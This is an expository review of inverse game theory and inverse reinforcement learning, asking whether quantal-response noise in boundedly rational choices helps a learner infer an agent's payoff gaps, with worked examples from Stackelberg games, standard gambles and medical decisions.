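# Whether the noise in boundedly rational behaviour helps a learner recover an agent's payoffs

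## What does it mean to recover an agent's payoffs from its behaviour?

To recover an agent's payoffs is to infer from its choices how much it wanted each of the things it could have chosen. The agent may be a shopper, a firm, an opponent in a game or a computer program. Its payoff for an outcome is a number that is higher the more it wants that outcome. (Economists also write "utility", and researchers who study decisions made in sequence write "reward".) The learner, who does the inferring, sees the choices but not the payoffs. Researchers call this problem "inverse" because ordinary game theory goes from payoffs to behaviour. It is called inverse game theory when the agent plays against others and inverse reinforcement learning when the agent acts over time. Real agents also make mistakes, and theorists call such agents boundedly rational. Under some conditions these mistakes help the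 learner recover the payoffs, although one would expect them to get in the way.

An agent's payoffs still apply in situations that differ from the recorded ones, so a learner who knows them can work out what the agent would do with new options, what it would accept in a bargain, or what to do on its behalf. A record of past choices is not enough for this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions a marketing analyst who has customers' purchase histories and wants to predict their response to a new offer, and an engineer who watches expert pilots or drivers and wants a reward function that will train a machine to do the same. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) adds a defender who studies attackers' responses to plan a better defence.

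### Rankings, gaps and the missing constant

A perfectly rational agent always plays its best response, the option with the highest expected payoff (the average payoff, weighted by how likely each outcome is). For example, a commuter might be able to go by train, by bus or on foot. If she takes the train whenever it runs and the bus whenever it does not, the learner can infer that she ranks the train first, the bus second and walking last. This ranking is ordinal information. Cardinal information also includes the payoff gaps, which are how much she prefers one option to another.

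The gaps between payoffs matter when her options involve risk. Suppose a new service is as good as the train half the time and otherwise leaves her to walk. If her payoffs for the train, the bus and walking are 10, 9 and 0, she prefers a certain bus, since 9 beats the new service's average of 5. If they are 10, 1 and 0, she takes the gamble, since 5 beats 1. Both sets of payoffs give the same ranking, so a learner who knows only the ranking can't predict which she will choose.

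Watching her take the train for ten more years would not help either. Statisticians distinguish identification from estimation. A payoff is identified if unlimited data would determine it, possibly up to some stated ambiguity. Estimation concerns how close a learner can get with the data it has. Kang's test for identification is whether two reward functions produce the same distribution of behaviour. If they do, no method that uses the behaviour alone can tell them apart. Solving an identification problem therefore requires a different kind of data or an extra assumption, whereas more of the same data is enough for an estimation problem.

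One ambiguity survives nearly everything. Add 5 to the commuter's payoff for every option and the gaps stay where they were, so the train is still best and by the same margin. The constant can even change from one situation to the next, provided that it is the same for all the options open to the agent at the time. Rain that makes every route equally more unpleasant leaves her choice alone. Wu and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it: one can add to the follower's payoffs any amount that depends only on the leader's action, and the follower behaves exactly as before. (For decisions made in sequence the ambiguity is wider, because a whole family of "shaped" rewards leads to the same behaviour.)

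So a learner can recover at most the gaps between payoffs. These are enough to predict choices, but not to determine whether the commuter is happy or better off than her neighbour.

### The quantal response formula

Much of the work on noisy agents uses one formula for the probability that the agent chooses option j:

P(j) = exp(λu_j) / Σ_k exp(λu_k)

Here u_j is the expected payoff of option j, and the sum runs over all the options. Game theorists call this rule quantal response, econometricians call it logit choice, and machine learning researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality. The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply choice follows payoffs. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random, and as λ goes to infinity it approaches best response. *Modeling Bounded Rationality of Agents During Interactions* (Guo and Gmytrasiewicz, 2011) uses an example with three options worth 0, 2 and 10. For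 these payoffs, a λ of 0.1 gives choice probabilities of about 20%, 25% and 55%, while a λ of 1 puts more than 99.9% on the best option.

Wu and colleagues cite laboratory estimates of λ for people that range from 4 to 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and they cite 7.6 as a common value. With λ at 7.6, a person choosing between two options picks the better one about 68% of the time when the payoffs differ by 0.1, and about 98% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

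Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another gives

P(j) / P(k) = exp(λ(u_j − u_k))

The added constant cancels here too. A second ambiguity remains because λ and the payoffs appear in the ratio only as a product. An agent with doubled payoffs and half the λ behaves identically, so a learner can recover the size of the payoff gaps only if it knows λ or fixes it by convention. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the payoffs and estimates λ. Their learner starts with an expected λ of 10 and watches an agent with the three options above. Thirty best choices in a row raise the estimate only to about 10.5, while three choices, one of each option, lower it to about 0.11. Part of the difference arises because the starting estimate already implied a nearly perfect agent.

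The formula grew out of psychology. According to *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018), Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959 wanted to explain why people comparing two lights or two sounds answered less consistently when the difference was small. Luce's simplest rule made the probability of choosing an option equal to its share of the total intensity. Applied to payoffs, this rule breaks down when some are negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the predicted behaviour. With payoffs of 1 and 2, for example, the worse option gets 33% of the choices, and adding 10 to both raises that to 48%. Replacing each payoff with its exponential fixes both problems.

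Economists were already using logit models in 1974, when Daniel McFadden derived the logit rule from a theory of people who maximise utility. He applied it to urban travel. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended the rule to games. In this equilibrium, every player responds noisily and correctly allows for the others' noise.

### Two derivations

The first derivation assumes a rational agent whose payoffs vary randomly. Before each choice, a random amount shifts each option's payoff, and the agent chooses the option with the highest shifted payoff. The shifts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, with a spread proportional to 1/λ. After multiplying by λ, option j's shifted payoff is λu_j plus a standard Gumbel draw, and the probability that such a draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

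Suppose option j scores exactly x. Its rival k scores less with probability exp(−e^(−(x − λu_k))). Option j wins if every rival scores less, so one multiplies these probabilities, which means adding up their exponents. Weighting by the chance that option j scores x in the first place, and integrating over all x, gives

P(j) = ∫ exp(λu_j) · e^(−x) · exp(−S·e^(−x)) dx = exp(λu_j) / S, where S = Σ_k exp(λu_k)

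and this is the quantal response formula. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits this result to Holman and Marley and a converse to McFadden: if the odds between two options never depend on what else is on offer, the noise has to be Gumbel. That condition can fail. A second bus line, nearly identical to the first, will probably take more passengers from the first bus than from the train. Other noise gives other rules. Gaussian noise, for example, leads to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes.

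The second derivation leaves the payoffs alone and pays the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. The agent chooses its probabilities q_j directly, so as to maximise

Σ_j q_j u_j + (1/λ) H(q), where H(q) = −Σ_j q_j log q_j

H is the entropy of the choice, which is zero when one option is certain and largest when all are equally likely. At the maximum, u_j − (1/λ)(log q_j + 1) must have the same value for every option. Hence log q_j equals λu_j plus a constant, and making the probabilities add up to one gives the formula again. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states the result for any noise level. Commuters presumably don't value randomness for its own sake, and Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality*, give a more natural explanation that also leads to logit choice. In their account, avoiding mistakes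 takes effort, and the agent weighs that effort against the payoff the mistakes would lose.

Kang proves that the two accounts, with matching noise levels, also agree for an agent that acts over time. They predict the same choices with the same probabilities, so a learner cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone. The difference matters if the learner has to serve the agent as well as predict its choices. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that a payoff shift may be an error in the agent's calculation, or a real influence on its payoff that the model leaves out. A good assistant would correct the commuter if she took the bus because she misread the timetable, but not if she took it because a friend was on board.

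The source of the randomness also matters. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), contrasts psychologists, who treat choice as random in itself, with McFadden, who treats each person's choice as deterministic and attributes the randomness to the analyst's lack of information. *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) describes a version of the second view in which each person's shifts stay fixed, so the same person always makes the same choice. Watching one commuter for a year is then no more informative than observing one choice. A learner can get choice frequencies only by observing many people, and those frequencies are evidence about the group's typical payoffs.

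*Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* calls all the usual arguments for the logit rule "a bit weak" and suggests that its real attraction is mathematical convenience. The choice of noise distribution matters because it can determine which payoffs a learner recovers. Haile and colleagues prove that for any payoffs, and any behaviour in which every option has some chance of being chosen, some distribution of shifts makes the two fit perfectly, even if the shifts must be independent across options. They also cite a 1994 result by Steven Berry that once the noise distribution is fixed, exactly one set of payoffs (up to the constant) fits the choice probabilities. The learner can therefore recover payoffs only by assuming a noise model. Goeree and colleagues reply that the standard assumption, independent shifts with the same distribution for every option, is already enough for strong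 and testable predictions. That is true when the payoffs are known, but a learner that has to infer them still depends on the shape it assumed for the distribution.

### Four kinds of error

Quantal response covers one kind of mistake, in which an error becomes less likely the more it lowers the agent's payoff. The commuter often takes the wrong route when it adds a minute to her trip, and rarely when it adds an hour.

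A tremble is an error whose probability does not depend on payoffs. Suppose a commuter absent-mindedly walks to the wrong platform on 5% of mornings. She does so equally often whether the mistake delays her by a minute or an hour, so a learner cannot use the 5% to infer the difference in payoff between the right platform and the wrong one.

Systematic biases push choices in a consistent direction. If one bad delay years ago left her convinced that the bus is always late, she will avoid it every day. Averaging over many days then makes the learner more confident in the wrong payoffs. Wu and colleagues list prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman's account of how people misjudge risks, among the models that quantal response does not cover.

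An agent also makes errors while it is still learning. A newcomer to the city takes the slow route because she has not yet tried the fast one. Her errors depend on her experience so far, and they tend to fade. Quantal response equilibrium excludes these errors by construction. As Goeree and colleagues explain, the players' beliefs already match how the others behave, so they have nothing left to learn.

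A single wrong choice looks the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, the learner has to see how the errors change with the stakes or over time.

### What the learner gets to see

In the easiest case, the learner sees the choice probabilities directly. Usually it sees only individual choices and must estimate the probabilities by counting. If the commuter takes the bus on one morning in ten, the learner can estimate that frequency to within about three percentage points from a hundred mornings. If she takes it on one morning in a thousand, she will most likely not take it at all in a hundred mornings, and the learner can conclude only that the payoff gap is large.

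Recovering payoffs also depends on how much control the learner has over the situations in which it observes the agent. Kang's learner has a fixed log of somebody else's decisions, so it sees only the situations that happened to arise. The leader in a Stackelberg game can choose the situations by committing to one strategy after another and observing each response. Wu and colleagues stress how different the two problems are. A passive learner may come to predict well in situations like those it has seen without ever recovering the payoffs. Their active leader can recover them using only as many well-chosen strategies as it has actions, provided it sees choice probabilities and knows λ.

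### Noise as nuisance and noise as evidence

Researchers have asked about noise in two ways. The older way assumes that the agent has definite preferences and that its errors obscure them, and asks how much data the learner needs for the errors to average out. Guo and Gmytrasiewicz take this approach when they treat the unobservable details of an agent's reasoning as noise around rational choice. On this view, a less noisy agent is always easier to learn from.

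In the other form, the learner uses the agent's errors to measure its payoffs. Wu and colleagues give the basic case in a paper subtitled "the Blessing of Bounded Rationality". If a follower plays two actions about equally often, the follower's payoffs from them must be close. A perfectly rational follower would never play the worse action, so the leader could not find out whether it was slightly worse or disastrous. The question here is how much more the learner can find out from an agent that errs than from one that does not, and a perfectly rational agent may be the hardest to learn from.

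## Why does a perfectly rational agent reveal so little, and when does it reveal more?

When a perfectly rational commuter takes the train, the learner can infer only that her payoff for the train is at least as high as her payoffs for the bus and for walking. If all three payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and every combination is equally likely beforehand, a third of the combinations fit this choice. If she takes the bus on a day without trains, the learner can also infer that her payoff for the bus is at least as high as her payoff for walking, which cuts the share to a sixth.

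An agent that acts over time also reveals only inequalities. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. Suppose the agent collects a reward R(s) in each state s and always takes action a₁. Its action cannot change the reward of the state it is already in, so only the states that the action leads to matter. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting condition. Action a₁ is optimal if, for every state s and every other action a,

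Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sums run over s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards, with later rewards counting for less. V depends linearly on R, so these are linear inequalities in the rewards. If two reward functions satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either.

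The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, because every action is optimal under it. Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring rewards that clearly separate the observed behaviour from the alternatives. That is a sensible way to choose a reward, but the rule then determines how much better the chosen action looks than the others. An agent that barely preferred its action would get the same estimate as one that strongly preferred it.

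Games with several players raise the same problem. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, ask how long it takes to compute payoffs that fit an equilibrium when the learner knows the probability of every combination of actions. Each equilibrium condition is again a linear inequality in the payoffs. A full table of payoffs grows exponentially with the number of players, so they study games that a few parameters can describe, such as games on a network in which only a player's neighbours affect its payoff. If the learner knows the network, linear programming finds suitable payoffs in polynomial time. If it must also pick the network from a list of candidates, the problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as many problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

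Wu and colleagues cite this among the negative results for perfectly rational agents, but the hardness comes from the unknown network. Even the efficient method finds only some payoffs that fit the behaviour, and these may not be the players' own. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the zero solution by requiring each player's parameters to add up to one, but in network games this still allows a player who values every outcome equally. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* selects the "incenter", roughly the point deepest inside the set of payoffs that fit. This makes the answer robust, but it still depends on the learner's choice of point.

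The learner needs to see the agent in different situations to narrow the set down. Kuleshov and Schrijvers mention drivers who choose routes on days when different roads are closed. Each closure adds inequalities. A learner who can create the situations, as the leader in a Stackelberg game can, should do better still.

### Searching for a follower's best responses

*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) uses a small game to show why a leader would want to know the follower's payoffs. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell below.

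| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players moved at once, the leader would play up, the follower would play left, and the leader would get 2. If she instead commits to playing up with probability x, the follower expects x from left and 1 − x from right. He plays right as long as x is at most one half, since by convention he breaks ties in her favour. Her best commitment is therefore x = 1/2, which earns her 3.5 on average.

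A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can find this switching point by trying values of x and halving the interval each time. The switching point also gives her cardinal information about those payoffs, because at that x the follower's gain from left when she plays up, weighted by x, equals his gain from right when she plays down, weighted by 1 − x. A switch at one half means the two payoff gaps are equal, and a switch at one quarter means the first is three times the second. A rational follower therefore reveals the relative sizes of his payoff gaps, provided the leader can find the strategies at which he switches.

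With more actions, finding them becomes the difficult part. If the leader has m actions, her possible strategies form a triangle (for three actions), a tetrahedron (for four) or a similar shape in higher dimensions. Flat boundaries divide this shape into regions, and within each region one of the follower's n actions is best. Letchford and colleagues set out to find all the boundaries, because these determine the optimal commitment. They do not try to recover the payoffs themselves. Their algorithm first tries random strategies until it has a point in every region. It then searches along lines between points in different regions to locate the boundaries. The number of observations it needs is of the order of

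F n log n + m n² L

where L is the number of bits of precision, and F is one divided by the share of the space that the smallest region takes up. The F comes from the random search, since a region that fills a millionth of the space takes about a million tries to hit. Letchford and colleagues describe their learning results as "mostly positive", which is fair if no important region is tiny. They argue that a solution in a tiny region would be too unstable to use anyway. They also assume a short-sighted follower, or a new one in every round, because a rational follower who knew that the leader was learning might mislead her.

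A region can be very small. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019) note in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* that F can be as large as 2^(mL), which is exponential in both the number of leader actions and the precision. Even with two leader actions, a region can be tiny. Suppose the leader again plays up with probability x, and the follower has an action A that pays him x, an action B that pays him 1 − x, and an action C that always pays him 0.5000005. Then C is his best response only when x is within 0.0000005 of one half. Random search would need about a million tries to find this region, and finding it may matter a lot to the leader, because her own payoff when he plays C could be anything.

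Peng and colleagues found a better way to look for hidden actions. The advantage of an undiscovered action over a known one changes linearly with the leader's strategy, so if it is positive anywhere in the region where the known action seems best, it is also positive at one of that region's corners. The leader therefore has to check only the corners. In the example, A seems best whenever x is above one half. That range has a corner at one half, where the leader would find C.

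The number of observations is then polynomial in m, n and L, plus the number of corners. There can be up to n times C(m+n, m) corners, where C(m+n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of m + n. This limit is 4,620 when the leader has two actions and the follower has twenty, and almost three trillion when both have twenty. The algorithm is no longer exponential in L. It is polynomial if either m or n stays fixed, but exponential when m and n grow together.

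In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of observations exponential in m, the leader's number of actions, to learn whether a rational follower would ever choose one given action. Peng and colleagues prove this with a game in which the leader knows nearly everything about the follower's payoffs, but not whether he would ever play one particular action. If he would, he plays it only when she spreads her probability almost evenly over a certain half of her own actions, and she doesn't know which half. The regions for different halves don't overlap, so each strategy she tries can test only one half. With 20 actions there are 184,756 halves, and with 40 there are about 138 billion. The leader gets a very large payoff if the follower plays the hidden action, so she cannot come close to the optimal commitment without finding out whether he would. The theorem therefore applies even to finding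 a near-optimal commitment, which is a much easier goal than recovering the follower's payoffs.

Later work repaired the algorithm without removing the exponential term. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, show that Peng and colleagues relied on strong assumptions, including that the follower settles ties in whatever way the algorithm needs. They also show that if a randomly drawn strategy happens to lie extremely close to a boundary, the search along a line can take a number of steps exponential in L. Their own algorithm limits the precision of the random strategies, and it tests a point just inside each corner instead of the corner itself. With probability at least 1 − ζ it finds an optimal commitment after a number of observations of the order of

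n² (m⁷ L log(1/ζ) + C(m+n, m))

if one ignores logarithmic factors. The last term is still exponential when m and n grow together, and the lower bound means that some such term has to be there.

These are worst cases, and games with more structure can be far easier. In a security game, a defender spreads guards over n targets, and the attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well the defender covers that target. To look for a hidden action, the defender therefore gives the target she is studying as much cover as its apparent region allows, and removes all cover from the targets that nobody has attacked yet. If the attacker still chooses the first target, he would never prefer an unattacked one anywhere in that region, so one observation replaces the search over corners. Peng and colleagues need on the order of n³L observations for such games. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014),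 in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, needed about n^6.5 L, and *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) reduces the dependence on the number of targets from n³ to roughly n.

In a general game, noise makes the search unnecessary, because a follower who errs will sometimes choose the hidden action whatever the leader does. This is why the bound that Wu and colleagues prove for quantal response has no exponential term.

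### Setting the stakes

The leader's task is hard partly because she can change only her own strategy. It is easier for a learner who can change the agent's stakes directly, and economists have long measured payoffs this way. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, describe the choice between a lottery and a guaranteed payoff as a common tool for doing so. The best-known version is the standard gamble.

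The learner wants to find the bus's payoff on a scale where the commuter's train has a payoff of 1 and walking has a payoff of 0. It offers her a choice between the bus for certain and a lottery that gives her the train with probability p and otherwise leaves her to walk. The lottery's expected payoff is p, so if she is perfectly rational, she takes the bus when the bus's payoff is above p and the lottery when it is below.

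Suppose her payoff for the bus is 0.9. The learner starts with p at 0.5, and she takes the bus, so the payoff is at least 0.5. The learner then tries 0.75 and 0.875, and she takes the bus both times. At 0.9375 she takes the lottery, which places the payoff between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each answer halves the interval. After six more questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, the learner knows that the payoff lies between about 0.8994 and 0.9004, an interval of width 1/1024. No ten yes-or-no questions could guarantee a narrower interval, because ten such answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases.

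The learner gets this precision from an agent that never errs. Each answer gives only an inequality, but the learner chooses the threshold each time, so successive answers narrow down the point where the agent is indifferent. At that point, her payoff for the bus equals a probability that the learner knows.

The method depends heavily on her rationality. If she slips on the first question, the learner searches the wrong half of the scale from then on and ends up near 0.5. She is also most likely to slip on close choices, which are the ones the method relies on for accuracy. With λ at the laboratory value of 7.6, she would answer the third question (0.9 for certain against 0.875 on average) correctly only about 55% of the time. A learner could repeat each question and take the majority answer, but would need many repetitions when she is nearly indifferent.

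*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) applies the same idea to sequential decisions. It splits a person's reward in each task into two parts. One part, such as a driver's concern for pedestrians, is the same in every task and unknown to the learner. The learner does know the other part, which is specific to the task, such as a reward for parking the car. The person always behaves optimally for the sum of the two.

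If the learner may choose the tasks, it can design them so that in every state except one reference state, the person can either stay for ever or move to the reference state, which is worth 0. The person stays if the state's unknown reward plus the task reward is above 0, and leaves if it is below. By raising or lowering the task reward after each demonstration, the learner can repeatedly halve the range in which the unknown reward may lie, as in the standard gamble. It can do this for all the states at once, because a single demonstration shows what the person does in each of them. The number of demonstrations therefore grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error, and does not depend on the number of states. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, eleven demonstrations narrow each one to an interval of width 1/1024.

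The zero reward is no longer a problem here, because the task reward supplies a unit of measurement. A person who cared only about the task would stay whenever the task reward was positive, and anybody else would behave differently in some task. Amin and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant.

In the next version, the learner no longer chooses the tasks. It proposes a way of acting in each task, and the person demonstrates the right way only if the proposal is worse than optimal by more than ε. The learner keeps a set of candidate rewards, shaped like an ellipsoid, and acts on the one at its centre. Each mistake shrinks the set by ruling out the candidates on one side of a cut through the centre. The learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards, and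 in the worst case no method makes fewer than about d log(1/ε).

This guarantee limits the learner's mistakes, but the learner may never identify the person's reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and never err again, while knowing almost nothing about how the person would behave elsewhere. In a third version, the surroundings stay fixed but the learner can change the task reward. It can recover the person's reward only if the person's options differ enough in the states they lead to. If every course of action leads to the same states equally often, no task reward will reveal the person's preferences. Amin and colleagues measure this difference between options with a "spread" score, and the error bound grows as the score approaches zero.

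Control over the stakes also helps in Stackelberg games. In *Learning a Stackelberg Leader's Incentives from Optimal Commitments*, Chen, Deng and colleagues reverse the usual roles by having the learner design followers to infer the payoffs of a rational leader. For example, a competitor of an online platform might open many accounts with invented profiles and record how the platform treats each one. With polynomially many such followers, the learner can construct payoffs that rank almost all outcomes as the leader does, including outcomes that involve randomised strategies. The learner cannot recover the few preferences that never affect what the leader does in equilibrium. The leader in the game of Peng and colleagues could not change the other player's payoffs, whereas this learner can choose the followers' payoffs so that the leader's behaviour reveals its preferences.

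### Uncertain decisions

Sometimes the variation arises without the learner having to create it. Laidlaw and Russell study an agent that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions without knowing which answer is right. Their main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat each patient for a heart attack. A correct decision has a loss of 0, treating a patient who doesn't need it has a loss of c, and failing to treat one who does has a loss of 1 − c. They show that any set of losses for the four possible outcomes can be reduced to this form, with a single number c, as long as correct decisions are better than incorrect ones.

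Suppose a patient is having a heart attack with probability q. Treatment then has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and no treatment has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treatment has the lower expected loss when q is above c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as a needless treatment has a c of 0.2 and treats everyone whose risk is at least 20%. If the learner sees the doctor send one patient home at 18% and treat another at 21%, it can infer that c is between 0.18 and 0.21.

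If tests always made the diagnosis certain, the learner would find out nothing about c, because every doctor would treat the patients with heart attacks and send the others home, whatever the doctor's c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that in this case, for any method of inference and any ε below 1/4, there is a value of c that the method will miss by at least ε with probability at least one half, however many decisions it is given.

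With uncertainty, the number of decisions needed depends on how many patients fall close to the doctor's threshold. Let p_c be the density of patients there, so that at least a share p_c·ε of them have a risk within ε above c, and at least as many within ε below. Then the learner can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to about 740. Laidlaw and Russell prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

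If the learner does not choose the cases and the risks are evenly spread, it would need about 3,800 decisions to estimate c to within 1/1024. Ten well-chosen standard gambles achieve similar precision.

Laidlaw and Russell also allow the doctor to be systematically wrong. A doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and make the best decisions that those two measurements allow. If the learner knows this, it can work out each patient's risk from the same two measurements, and the formula above still applies. (The set of rules the doctor might use has to be such that a higher c only ever turns decisions to treat into decisions not to treat.)

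If the learner doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the number of decisions is of the order of

(α/ε + 1/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)) / p_c

up to logarithmic factors. Here d measures the variety of the rules that the doctor might be using. The number α comes from a smoothness condition, which limits how quickly the doctor's rule can diverge from the best rules based on other information as c changes. Laidlaw and Russell give a case in which this condition fails and the learner cannot identify c. Even when the condition holds, halving the error can take four times as many decisions, instead of twice as many.

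The doctor in all these results makes no random errors. Laidlaw and Russell rejected Boltzmann rationality as a model of mistakes because it cannot represent somebody who always ignores the same evidence. They also rejected the weaker assumption that the doctor's decisions are merely close to optimal, because c then cannot be identified even with unlimited data. Uncertainty helps the learner because each patient is a gamble at different odds. The model assumes that the learner knows these odds, meaning how likely each condition is given the evidence, which Laidlaw and Russell admit is rarely true in practice. It also assumes that the doctor weighs probabilities as expected-payoff theory requires. If a doctor overestimated every risk, the learner would mistake this for a stronger dislike of missed heart attacks.

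### Noise as a substitute for variation

The variation in these examples works much like the noise in quantal response, because both let the learner measure a payoff gap by comparing it with something that varies. If the noise comes from random shifts in her payoffs, the commuter takes the bus when those shifts favour it by more than the payoff gap. Similarly, the learner of Amin and colleagues adds a task reward and observes whether it outweighs the person's own preference.

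The learner knows the task reward and can adjust it after each answer, but it never sees the random shifts and has to assume their distribution. Noise is therefore a poorer substitute for adjusting the reward. A learner that sets the task reward halves its error with each answer from a rational agent, while one that estimates a payoff gap from how often the agent errs needs about four times as many observations to halve its error.

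Noise becomes valuable when the learner has no other source of variation. An analyst with a log of past purchases cannot change the prices, and some decisions always come with the same options or with no uncertainty about the outcome. A learner that can ask questions may still only be able to describe a gamble, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people can find such comparisons hard to judge in the abstract. A doctor's real decisions, for example, may therefore be better evidence than answers about imaginary patients.

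A Stackelberg leader may also be unable to learn more about a rational follower's payoffs by changing her commitment. In an example from Wu and colleagues, one of the follower's actions gives him a payoff of 1 and the other gives him 0.9, whatever the leader does. A rational follower always chooses the first action, so the leader doesn't need to know the size of the gap. A quantal responder with λ = 7.6 chooses the second action about 32% of the time. The leader's best commitment against a rational follower gives her 1.1 when he plays the first action and −99 when he plays the second, so against the quantal responder she would lose about 31 on average. His errors make the payoff gap matter to her, and they also let her estimate it.

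## How can a mistake reveal how much an agent cares, and how much noise is best?

A learner can run the quantal response formula backwards, from how often an agent chooses each option to how far apart the payoffs are. For two options A and B, the formula makes the ratio of their probabilities equal to exp(λ(u_A − u_B)). Taking logarithms gives

log(P(A) / P(B)) = λ(u_A − u_B)

The left side is called the log-odds of A over B. The learner can estimate it by counting choices, and it is proportional to the payoff gap.

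Suppose an agent picks A over B 69 times in 100, and C over D 90 times in 100. The log-odds are log(69/31) = 0.80 and log(90/10) = 2.20. If λ is the same for both pairs, the payoff gap between C and D is about 2.75 times the gap between A and B. A perfectly rational agent with the same payoffs would pick A and C every time, so the learner would see no difference between the two pairs.

The learner can work out this ratio without knowing λ. At the laboratory value of 7.6, the gaps themselves are about 0.11 and 0.29.

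A hundred choices per pair give only a rough estimate of the ratio of the gaps. The standard error of a log-odds estimate from n choices is about 1/√(np(1−p)), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. This is 0.22 for A and B and 0.33 for C and D, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 5. The learner can be fairly confident that the gap between C and D is larger, but can't tell whether it is twice or four times as large.

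Log-odds also add up along a chain of options. If the commuter takes the train over the bus 69% of the time, and the bus over walking 90% of the time, her log-odds for the train over walking should be 0.80 + 2.20 = 3.00, so she should choose the train over walking about 95% of the time. The learner can test the formula without knowing her payoffs by checking this prediction against her choices.

### Equally often noticed differences

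The idea is much older than the formula. In the nineteenth century Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Psychologists have since built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied the same technique to payoffs. They cite the psychophysical adage that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people always or never notice them.

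The exception covers the perfectly rational agent. Davidson and Marschak imagine a person who always takes six cents over five and $5,000 over nothing. If equal choice frequencies meant equal gaps in value here too, the sixth cent would be worth as much to this person as the $5,000.

Davidson and Marschak object to treating inconsistent choices as a sign of indifference. If anyone who picked A on Monday and B on Tuesday counted as not caring which they got, people would count as indifferent between almost everything. This rule would also discard the difference between choosing A 69 times in 100 and choosing it 90 times, which is the evidence the learner needs.

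Turning a frequency into a distance requires a curve that relates the two. Thurstone, who introduced pairwise comparison according to *Preference measurement and application to choice theory* (Čaklović, 2019), used a Gaussian curve. On that curve, 69% corresponds to 0.50 standard deviations and 90% to 1.28, so the gap between C and D would be about 2.6 times the gap between A and B, instead of 2.75.

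Gérard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gave conditions under which a learner can recover payoffs without knowing the curve. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) restates them. The "quadruple condition" says that, for any four options a, b, c and d, if the agent picks a over b at least as often as c over d, it must also pick a over c at least as often as b over d. This has to hold if frequencies follow payoff gaps, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged into u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). The other condition, solvability, requires enough options to fill in the intermediate frequencies. For example, if the agent picks a over b more than 80% of the time and a over c less than 80% of the time, there must be some option that it rejects in favour of a exactly 80% of the time.

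When both conditions hold, one can assign payoffs to the options so that a higher choice frequency always means a larger payoff gap. Davidson and Marschak add that these payoffs are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so they contain cardinal information.

A learner could build the scale by looking for midpoints. Davidson and Marschak call c a "stochastic midpoint" of a and b if the agent picks a over c as often as it picks c over b. If the same strictly rising curve applies to every pair, the payoff of c must then lie halfway between those of a and b, whatever the curve's exact shape. The learner can then find the midpoint of each half to mark off the quarters, and keep dividing the scale in the same way.

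This requires many options. Suppose there are only three, and the agent picks a over c most often, a over b less often, and b over c least often but still more than half the time. The payoff of b can then lie anywhere in the lower half of the range between c and a. To estimate payoffs more precisely from few options, a learner has to assume a specific curve relating choice frequencies to payoff gaps, such as the logit formula. If we assume only that the commuter's choice frequencies rise with the payoff gap, she must take the train over walking at least 90% of the time, whereas the logit formula predicts 95%.

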